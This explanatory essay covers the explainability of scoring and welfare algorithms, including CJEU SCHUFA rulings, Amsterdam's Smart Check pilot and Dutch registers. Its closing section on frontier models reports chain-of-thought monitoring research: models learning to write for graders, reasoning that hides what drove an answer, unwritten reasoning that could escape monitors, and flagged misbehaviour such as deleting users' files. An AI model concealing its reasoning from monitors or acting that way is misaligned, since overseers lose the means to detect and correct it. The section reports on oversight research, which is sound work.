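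Governments seem to have been more worried about other parts of the judgment. *Improving compliance with the judgment in case C-817/19*, a Council of the European Union discussion paper from September 2022, deals at length with which flights to cover and how long to keep data. Some countries had reported that flights within the EU made up about three-quarters of their units' workload. On the criteria, it raises the question of how to inform passengers without making the criteria less useful in future. If the units were already using profiles written by investigators, the ruling prevented them from moving to self-learning models later but did not require them to redesign an existing model.

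### Italy's knowable algorithm

Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, was less concerned with the type of model. Teachers complained that software used in a national hiring drive had sent them to distant provinces, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. In ruling 2270 of April 2019, the court accepted that software could make such decisions but held that the algorithm must be knowable. Teachers and judges must be able to learn who wrote it, how it reaches a decision, what priorities it applies and which data it uses. The teachers won because nobody could tell how the software had allocated the posts.

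In December, in ruling 8472 and others on a related transfer scheme, the court added that a person must be able to check and overrule the algorithm, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. The court also refused to protect the suppliers' confidentiality, reasoning that a company whose tools are used to exercise public authority accepts the transparency this requires. In Houston, by contrast, the judge would have let the vendor keep its secret and overturned the school district's policy.

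Placement software applies rules about rankings and preferences, so the ministry could make the software knowable by documenting it. The ministry kept automated placement and later extended it to temporary posts. The rulings had more effect on purchasing. Italy's 2023 public procurement code includes the court's principles and requires contracting bodies to obtain the source code when they buy tools to automate their own procedures.

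### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A person subject to such a decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it.

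Credit bureaus could avoid this duty. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023, C-634/21), a woman who was refused a loan had asked the German bureau SCHUFA how it calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. Lenders generally don't know how the bureau calculates the score, so if that argument had succeeded, nobody would have had to explain it.

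The judges closed that gap by treating the score itself as a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on how much lenders rely on the score, not on the model's complexity. The article covers a computerised scorecard with 12 factors in the same way as a neural network, but it would not cover a scorecard calculated by hand, because that involves no automated processing.

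### What the bureau has to explain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

An expert appointed by a Vienna court set out what the bureau should disclose: CK's data, the formula, the value she received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The bureau would also have to list other scores calculated under the same rule over a year, so that she could check her own. These requirements closely match what a scorecard contains. A bureau using boosted trees could not supply fixed values for each factor. If the CJEU had made the expert's list the minimum disclosure, European bureaus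 would have had a strong reason to return to scorecards.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the CJEU required the credit bureau to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and complexity does not excuse a failure to explain. The court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell CK, the person scored, how far different data would have changed the result. A bureau can work that out for any model by changing the person's data and running the model again.

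The ruling leaves bureaus free to use black-box models, but makes it important that they explain the model they applied rather than a simpler substitute. Dun & Bradstreet had to account for any difference between the equal-weight result it gave CK and the assessment that led to her refusal.

The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a business secret. A bureau that claims secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling weakens one commercial reason for building opaque models, but a bureau can still hope to keep its exact weights confidential.

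### How German courts and lenders responded

German courts disagreed about whether lenders rely on SCHUFA's scores enough for Article 22 to apply. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a March 2025 ruling in which a court in Bamberg inferred from the score's commercial use and letters from banks that the score played a determining role. Nine days later, LG München II (2025), a regional court in Munich, found no automated decision and therefore no duty to explain the score's logic. It also accepted the trade-secret defence.

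That November, the Wiesbaden court that had referred the SCHUFA case to the CJEU sided with a consumer. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the court ruled that SCHUFA had failed to explain the specific factors and weights behind a score of 85.96 per cent.

On October 21, 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside earlier rulings and sent four cases back to Dresden for rehearing, ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, explains that the right to more detail depends on whether the company based its decision largely on the score. A consumer may struggle to prove this, because usually only the company knows how it decided. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, argues that the rulings set a dangerous course and received too little attention because SCHUFA was already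 replacing its old model.

Lenders can respond to this test without changing the model. SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, said a few customers had changed their processes after the 2023 ruling, according to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*. She also said a score alone should not disqualify an applicant. A bank whose staff genuinely weigh the score against income and other evidence may avoid Article 22 while using the same score.

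A bill that might have settled the question had its first reading in the German parliament in May 2024, but it stalled when the governing coalition broke up. According to vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, the bill would have strengthened consumers' rights to transparent scoring.

### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA redesigned its model and gave up accuracy to make the score easier to explain. It had been using more than 50 scores, some for particular industries and others for single customers. Interactions between factors made the effect of a new credit card so hard to state that people using SCHUFA's online simulator could learn only that the effect depended on the individual case.

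| | Earlier scores | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Number | More than 50 | One, apart from customer-specific models |
| Factors affected by a new credit card | Six | Two or three at most |
| What consumers saw | A separate weighted average | The same score as companies |
| Form | Percentages | 100 to 999 points, from 12 criteria |

Birkholz admitted that the weighted average consumers used to see "does not actually play a role" in decisions. CK had faced a similar problem in Austria. Showing consumers and businesses the same score solves this problem without any explanation software.

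SCHUFA removed interactions between factors as far as possible and favoured factors for which risk only rises or only falls as the value increases, such as the number of loans taken out in the past year. According to SCHUFA, a person can now add up the points for each criterion. This is a points scorecard, the kind of model Fair, Isaac was selling in the 1950s.

Andre Muhle, head of SCHUFA's decision-making strategies department, said that newer data alone would have made the score significantly better at separating good risks from bad ones. Dropping factors that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, offset that gain and left accuracy at about its earlier level. Heise online gives no figure for the size of the gain.

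A readable score still drew criticism. vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose ratings had fallen although their finances had not changed. One consumer in Bavaria found the fall neither transparent nor justified. In lecture slides, the lawyer Katrin Blasek (2025) welcomed the greater clarity and the removal of age and address as criteria. But she asked whether SCHUFA was replacing one black box with another if it justified the points for each criterion only by citing its statistics.

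The timing makes it hard to credit the CJEU's ruling for SCHUFA's new score. SCHUFA began the project in 2022, more than a year before the ruling in its case, and Birkholz said the case was not about the scoring algorithm, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Schufa*. SCHUFA attributes the new score to changes in borrowing and public demand for transparency. But the Wiesbaden court had referred the case in October 2021, so SCHUFA knew when it started that it might have to explain its scores. Birkholz also mentioned criticism from politicians. A combination of legal and political pressure is a more plausible explanation for the new score than the judgment alone.

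For the new score, SCHUFA mainly gave up factors and interactions, a smaller change than moving from a black box to a scorecard. Birkholz said SCHUFA would keep logistic regression and avoid complex AI because of the "loss of explainability". SCHUFA now lists both logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees among its methods but does not specify which scores use which.

Lenders are slowly adopting SCHUFA's new score, which is more inspectable. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25 per cent of the companies that used its industry scores have switched, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers to have switched by the end of 2026 and set a transition period lasting until the end of 2028. Model supervision is delaying adoption because banks generally have to notify their supervisor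 and get approval before they switch.

### Article 86 and the high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. The Act generally classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or help public bodies decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 86 applies when a decision based on such a system's output significantly affects a person, and that person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

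A bank that adds a human reviewer to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR could still owe an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. The right under Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it will mainly be used in cases the GDPR leaves out. The required explanation is closer to the American notice than to the French duty to explain an algorithm in detail, and a bank could probably provide it with a black-box model and a reliable list of factors.

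The high-risk duties affect design more directly. Builders must manage risks, document their design choices, test accuracy and keep logs. They must also make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, which helps a bank explain a score it bought from a bureau. Staff must be able to oversee the system and override its output. Public bodies and lenders must assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The Act does not limit high-risk uses to particular types of model.

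These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit and benefits systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which follows the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026. Its practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful, because it covers only high-risk systems and the amendments also postponed the rules for classifying them.

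The Act may favour simple models through its definition of AI. In guidelines issued in February 2025, the Commission placed some uses of linear and logistic regression outside that definition because it considered them no more than basic data processing. The guidelines aren't binding, and it is unclear whether the exemption covers credit scores. If it does, a bureau could avoid the high-risk duties by using regression, and would have a stronger reason to choose a simple model than any right to explanation in the Act gives it.

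Under the Act's transitional rules, however, the high-risk duties will apply to a system already in service only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2, 2030. A private lender may therefore have a reason to keep an old black-box model unchanged, because redesigning it to be easier to explain could trigger those duties.

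## Public algorithm registers and the welfare model Amsterdam built to be explained

A public agency can describe a system in an algorithm register before using it to make decisions that people might dispute. An official who expects to write such an entry has some reason to choose a model that is easy to describe. Amsterdam built such a model, Smart Check, to screen welfare applications, and submitted it to the Dutch national register in spring 2023.

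### What a register entry contains

*Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, describes the tool's purpose and status, the assessments the city had carried out, and the records used by the model, such as housing situation, earlier benefits, income and assets. It also describes how staff would handle flagged applications. One enforcement officer would check whether an application deserved investigation, another would investigate, and an employee from a different department would decide.

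In the register entry, the city disclosed that the model used 15 data points and historical data, but not what type of model it was. Under "technical design", the city repeated its case for the pilot, arguing that the tool would be fairer and more effective than staff and would spare people needless investigations. It gave no weights or error rates.

The entry is also out of date. The city marked the tool as out of use from September 2023 and last edited the page in September 2025. The page still includes the claims that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic, although the pilot had undermined both claims two years before that edit.

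Other entries have gaps. In the Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* list, the city classifies a face-comparison tool as "impactful" but leaves its impact-assessment field empty.

### Who files, and what happens if they don't

The Dutch government launched the national register in 2022, partly because parliament had asked for one. The interior ministry, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), counted 1,000 algorithms in it in September 2025, up from 675 in January. The ministry had considered making registration a legal duty but decided it was too early. An agency that registers nothing therefore breaks no registration law, but its minister may face questions from members of parliament, who have tabled several motions about gaps in the register.

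Ministries give priority to publishing register entries for high-risk AI systems and "impactful" algorithms, which have direct legal consequences for people or influence how the government classifies them. Their progress in 2025 was uneven. The justice ministry reported that it and the asylum ministry had published 3 of their 10 known high-risk systems and 11 of their 22 impactful algorithms (JenV, 2025). According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Netherlands Enterprise Agency had published 9 of 38 newly identified algorithms, though some of the rest may be too minor to need an entry. The finance ministry had published 98 (MinFin, 2025).

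According to the social affairs ministry, the Social Insurance Bank had registered all the high-risk and impactful algorithms it knew of, including ones that select people for checks. The defence ministry was still listing its algorithms and planned to examine later whether it could publish any of them.

Nobody has a full count of the algorithms in use, so the register's total of 1,000 doesn't indicate how complete it is. The interior ministry has asked the government's auditors to test the quality and completeness of the entries.

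Central government has until the end of 2026 to register the algorithms that select people for checks, according to *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), a letter to parliament from DG Digitaliseringsbeleid Samenleving en Overheid. Agencies may leave out selection criteria that fraudsters could exploit, the same reason the government gave for keeping SyRI's indicators secret. The government is waiting for a policy study before deciding how to tell individuals that an algorithm selected them. An evaluation sent with the letter found that agencies' human-rights assessments of algorithms vary greatly in depth, so a completed assessment field offers limited reassurance.

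### Helsinki, the UK and Canada

Amsterdam and Helsinki voluntarily opened the first city algorithm registers together in September 2020. Helsinki's register began mostly with chatbots and library tools. Amsterdam's early entries included parking control and a model for detecting illegal holiday rentals.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, covers more technical detail than Amsterdam gave about Smart Check, including a model's architecture and performance. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024, by policy rather than statute. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025.

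Canada requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions, and to publish the result. Officials answer a questionnaire that produces a risk score, and the score places the system at one of four levels. A department may reduce the score by 15 per cent if its safeguards earn at least 80 per cent of the available marks. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

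Two of the Canadian questions concern the model itself, and officials must say whether the algorithm is a trade secret and whether its process will be hard to interpret or explain. A yes to either adds points, so a department whose system falls just inside a stricter level could move to a less strict one by choosing a simpler model. This incentive is more direct than the one a register entry provides, but it is weak because most of the points depend on the decision and the people it affects. The department could also keep the complex model and earn the deduction through consultation and testing.

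### Whether registration changed any models

In 2021, the researchers Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen called the early city registers "ethics theater." They argued that the cities had listed a limited set of systems and made municipal AI look ordinary, while the contested uses of algorithms in welfare and policing got little attention. They were responding to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had welcomed the registers as a way for residents to learn about the AI their city uses and have a say in it.

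Later events partly support both sides. Amsterdam registered Smart Check, a highly contested system, before its pilot ended, and the Social Insurance Bank has listed its risk-selection tools. But central government has left registering many of its risk-selection tools until last, and Smart Check's entry gave critics little to dispute beyond the list of data.

The Dutch Algorithm Register sorts systems by impact, so the total number of entries doesn't show how many use machine learning. Many entries describe simple systems. *Application form Bbz* covers an online form that self-employed people in Amsterdam use to apply for benefits. A decision tree either awards the benefit automatically or passes the application to an employee. Another entry covers software that blacks out personal data in documents. An agency can register a decision tree like the one in the benefits form without reconsidering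 its design.

Evidence that listing an algorithm in a public register changed its design is hard to find. One Dutch benefits body, the Inlichtingenbureau, now expects to list fewer algorithms than it once announced, partly because it ended a service. The Ministry of Social Affairs does not link the lower number to the register. Amsterdam had already built, tested and corrected its welfare model, Smart Check, before it wrote the register entry. Welfare recipients did change the model, but in meetings more than a year earlier.

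### Why Amsterdam chose a readable model

Amsterdam had scored welfare applicants before. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes a Fraud Scorecard used by Amsterdam, Leiden and other Dutch cities. The scorecard, which dated from more than 20 years ago, counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. If it worked like other scorecards, an official could have read it easily, but that did not make those factors acceptable.

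The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over childcare benefits. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening of applications. Caseworkers did this by hand and sent suspicious cases to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

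The city chose an explainable boosting machine, the additive model with one readable curve per input. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes the city's preference for an explainable algorithm over "more opaque alternatives" to its effort to follow guidelines on responsible AI. Staff would be able to see which data had led to a flag. Recent scandals and officials' good intentions pushed the city towards a readable model, which no court had ordered it to use.

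The published accounts give no scores for the alternative models, so it is unknown how much performance, if any, Amsterdam lost by choosing a model it could explain. The pilot's poor results don't show that the choice hurt performance, because boosted trees trained on the same records might have done just as badly.

The city presented its plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. At the council's urging, the city removed some of the model's inputs, including age. The council still opposed the project, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It also wrote that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Making the model readable could not resolve that objection, because the council was questioning whether the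 city should score applicants at all.

### Testing the model for bias

Smart Check's curves can't show whether it makes more mistakes about migrants, because nationality was not one of its inputs. To find out, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, had experts recheck the ones it flagged, and counted the mistakes by group. The rechecks had no consequences for the applicants.

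Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives error rates for the city's first model. The figures below scale those rates to 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate | 530 | 403 |
| Wrong flags as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |
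| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 40% | 33% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the gap was wider among people with nothing to investigate. Among flagged applicants, however, the flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch, and someone could cite this to defend the model to non-Dutch applicants.

The city chose to equalise the share of people in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It regarded how often a flag was correct as a narrower question of efficiency.

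Even if the model had succeeded on the city's measure, gaps would have remained on others. If it had wrongly flagged 150 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, that would have been 28 per cent of the 530 Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, but 37 per cent of the 403 non-Dutch ones. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But if the groups differ in the share of applicants who warrant investigation, no model that wrongly flags anyone can close every gap.

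The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, more often sending women and Dutch nationals to investigators without cause.

### Reweighting the records

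The city tried to correct the nationality bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to everyone else.

Suppose investigators have found problems with 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western ones. The standard version of this technique gives a weight of 1.25 to each of the 40 Western applicants with problems and the 40 non-Western applicants without them, and a weight of 0.83 to each of the other 120 people. In the weighted data, half of each group has problems, so using an input such as the number of addresses purely as a stand-in for nationality no longer helps the model predict them.

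In the city's internal tests, reweighting almost removed the difference between Western and non-Western applicants, and the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the reliability of flags now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap also grew. The city had not tested for parenthood, and this fault came to light only when journalists asked for the figures.

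Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model corrected for migration background could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* describes a study, completed at the City of Amsterdam in October 2020, which found that fairness formulas "don't always deliver on their promises". How much they reduced predictive power depended mainly on the quality of the original data.

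Smart Check's original data were poor. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and admitted that what counted as "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been harsher on one group, the model could learn the same bias. Reading the model's curves would not reveal this, because curves based on biased judgments can look sensible.

### The 2023 pilot

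The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in mid-2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's register entry gives April to July. The model sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, though the city had built it to send fewer. It was also hardly any better at finding cases that deserved investigation.

The excess of flags has a likely explanation. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such records will overestimate everyone's risk unless someone adjusts it. Suppose half of the training cases had problems, 7 per cent of real applicants do, and the score is a probability. An applicant at the cutoff of 0.56 has odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, in the training data. In the real population the odds are

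1.27 × (0.07/0.93) ≈ 0.096

which is a probability of about 9 per cent. The model would be sending people to investigators on a one-in-eleven chance.

Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could have fixed this by raising the cutoff. In an additive model, lowering the constant would have the same effect without changing any of the curves. A black-box model would have needed the same adjustment, and moving its cutoff would have been just as easy.

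The bias was harder to explain because it had changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also treated these groups worse. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city with nothing to compare it with, but Pulitzer Center describes staff reviewing the same applications in parallel, at least at the start.

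The pilot may also have been too small to establish how biased the model was. Suppose it scored 800 men and 800 women, and wrongly flagged 16.4 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. The women's rate is 22 per cent higher, but the difference amounts to only 29 people, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 16. The city would have needed several thousand more applications to be confident, and each wrong flag would have exposed someone to an investigation.

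### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias.

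Money was probably not decisive. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, far less than one year of the projected savings. But those savings depended on the model performing better than caseworkers, which it did not do in the pilot.

After ending the project, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The model was easier to reject because the city had measured its faults and had to defend them to the council, while it had measured the caseworkers' faults only as a benchmark.

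Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said afterwards that it had perhaps been unfortunate to start with "one of the most complicated systems". The model had 15 inputs and readable curves. Data scientists regard such models as simple, but the city still had to deal with the labels, weights, cutoff and competing definitions of fairness.

### How outsiders examined Rotterdam's black box

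Rotterdam had chosen the opposite kind of model from Amsterdam. From 2017 it used a fraud-detection system, built by the consultancy Accenture, that was based on gradient-boosted trees with 315 inputs, some of which recorded caseworkers' impressions. According to Lighthouse Reports, the system ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. The city said it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

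In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers recounts that reporters sent records requests to governments across Europe, and only Rotterdam handed over a model file, after a year of negotiation. Officials also accidentally released the training data by leaving them in the source code of some charts they sent.

With the file, the reporters could change one input, such as whether the person was a parent, and see how far the score moved, so they didn't need a readable model. They found that the system discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The Pulitzer Center credits the investigation, published in 2023, with forcing the city to suspend the system. But Feathers reports that Rotterdam had stopped using it in 2021, so the investigation can't have caused the withdrawal.

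Some Dutch experts who later considered the case objected to the type of model. They concluded that everyone involved in selecting a resident for review should be able to explain the selection, and that boosted trees were too complex for this. Their advice would steer a city towards a model like Amsterdam's. It would also help investigators, who have to search the whole file for a reason when they can't tell why the computer picked someone.

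### What explainability contributed

Amsterdam responded immediately to journalists' 2023 records request and supplied documents, code and several versions of the model. It could not legally share individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests for city staff to run on the real data, and staff returned totals for eight demographic groups. The journalists had to place some trust in the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign, however, that the city had altered the figures.

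Those tests compare a model's flags with what investigators found, so they work on any model, readable or not. They revealed the bias by nationality, its reversal in the pilot and the effect on parents. The readable design let the journalists make up an applicant and follow how each answer changed the score, and it let staff see which data lay behind a flag. It also had few enough inputs for the Participation Council to argue over them individually, which would have been difficult with 315 inputs.

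Amsterdam's choice of a readable model and its openness about the system probably had the same cause. Officials had worked for years to build a fair system, so they chose a model they could explain, and they were happy to show it to reporters because they expected it to pass scrutiny. Rotterdam's officials might have resisted disclosure just as long even if their system had been a readable scorecard.

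Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* reports that the Dutch national human rights institute has since been advised that measuring bias may not be enough to judge the risk of discrimination, and that regulators should look at the wider context. Nearly thirty organisations, including government bodies and campaign groups, have written a non-binding joint guideline on applying fairness methods to profiling algorithms. Amsterdam had already done most of what such guidelines recommend, and Bodaar said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

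## What it would cost to make a frontier model inspectable

Amsterdam's welfare model had 15 inputs that people could argue over. A frontier model has no such list because it takes in whatever text people type and documents they attach, and it may return a legal memo or a working program.

### Why there is no scorecard to fall back on

A lender that gives up boosted trees can go back to a scorecard, usually losing a few AUC points or less. It can do this because someone can decide in advance which factors to score and what counts as a good outcome, namely repayment. The developer of a general-purpose model can't specify the factors or the outcome in advance.

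Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predict the next one. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible inputs that are 20 tokens long. A scorecard for text would need rows for features like sarcasm, a missing bracket or a reference to something three pages earlier, and nobody has a complete list of these features.

Inspectable language models exist. A very simple one counts how often each word follows the two words before it, and anyone can look up the count behind a prediction. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, its table could need 2.5 billion rows, and it would still ignore everything more than two words back. It can't follow instructions or write programs. No known inspectable model comes close to frontier models on open-ended tasks.

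In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence from a "much simpler and less interpretable process", training a predictor on a very large body of data. The builder of a scorecard chooses each factor and can defend it, whereas the developer of a language model chooses the data and the network's architecture, and training sets the model's parameters.

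The small accuracy losses in credit are weak evidence about language models, because Cynthia Rudin's case for inspectable models concerns tabular data, and text isn't organized into columns of defined variables.

The methods that lenders use to compute reasons afterwards aren't easy to apply to language models either. An exact Shapley calculation that treated each word of a 100-word prompt as a factor would need about 10^30 scores, most of them for incoherent text. A bank can reduce that number by grouping related inputs, but a prompt has no standard groups. A bank also has only one score to divide among the factors, while a language model's answer may run to thousands of tokens, each with its own probability.

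### Keeping the chain of thought readable

Developers instead rely on partial substitutes, mainly the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering. A person can read this text for signs of a mistake or an intention to misbehave, but usually another model does.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They argued that on hard problems the written reasoning is part of the calculation. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work it can do before it produces each token, so in a longer calculation it has to write down intermediate results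 and read them back. On easier problems it may write out its reasoning, but it doesn't have to. A model's written reasoning can also differ from what drove its answer.

Korbak and colleagues expected several changes that appeal to developers to make models' reasoning less readable. Developers might reward a model for reasoning that looks good, which could teach it to write for the grader. They might also adopt designs that carry intermediate results forward as numbers instead of words. A developer that wants to keep the reasoning readable has to forgo these changes, along with whatever speed or ability they would have brought. The researchers asked developers to measure readability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and consider them when deciding on training and release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model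 if its reasoning was easier to read.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an inexpensive measurement in which a language model grades a chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Frontier models scored high at the time. But a chain of thought can meet both criteria and still omit what determined the answer, just as a refusal letter can omit the real reason for the refusal.

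OpenAI's researchers tried to test for that in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In some of their tests they changed the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and checked whether a second model could tell from the chain of thought that the change had influenced the answer. In others, the second model had to identify the steps taken or predict a property of the output, such as whether a program cheated on its tests. They scored the results as

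g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the cases it should flag and clears 90 per cent of the rest scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the cases it should.

OpenAI's researchers, unlike Blattner and Spiess in their tests of credit software, knew what had influenced the answer because they had made the change themselves. They found that reading a model's chain of thought worked better than watching only its actions, and that longer chains were typically easier to monitor. They could generally monitor frontier models, though not perfectly.

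OpenAI's researchers found that a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, get similar ability, and monitor it more easily. However, the smaller model takes more computing overall. The computing needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the weights a model learns) times the number of tokens the model writes. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with 300 billion parameters needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, and one with 100 billion needs 6,000. The smaller model would use twice as much computing, and the user would wait longer.

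As with FICO's labour-intensive scorecards, the developer spends more money to keep the performance. This works only where a smaller model can match a larger one by reasoning for longer. That may not be possible for the hardest tasks, which the largest model can barely do at full effort.

### What the system cards of 2026 report

As late as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Six months later the company reported a substantial decline.

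OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reports that Astra wrote shorter chains of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that more of them were empty or nearly empty. Much of the gap between the two models closed when OpenAI compared chains of the same length, which suggests that Astra was mainly writing less and was only sometimes less candid in what it wrote.

Some of the gap remained even in long chains of reasoning. In one set of health questions, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained a rationale that seemed unrelated to the change. A lender would do much the same if its refusal letter named a harmless factor instead of the real one. Astra's final answers to these questions still mentioned the influence of the change more often than Sol's did. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but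 monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing anything down. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AISI found Astra could solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI saw a similar jump when it switched off Astra's reasoning, and has no plans to offer the model in that form.

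OpenAI released Astra anyway because it behaved better in other tests. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the company's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) describes models that may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. But the evidence for safety comes partly from monitoring. OpenAI's monitor reads the chain of thought as well as the actions, so Astra could have been flagged less partly because it reveals less. That probably doesn't explain most of the difference, since serious misbehaviour, such as deleting a user's files, usually shows in the actions.

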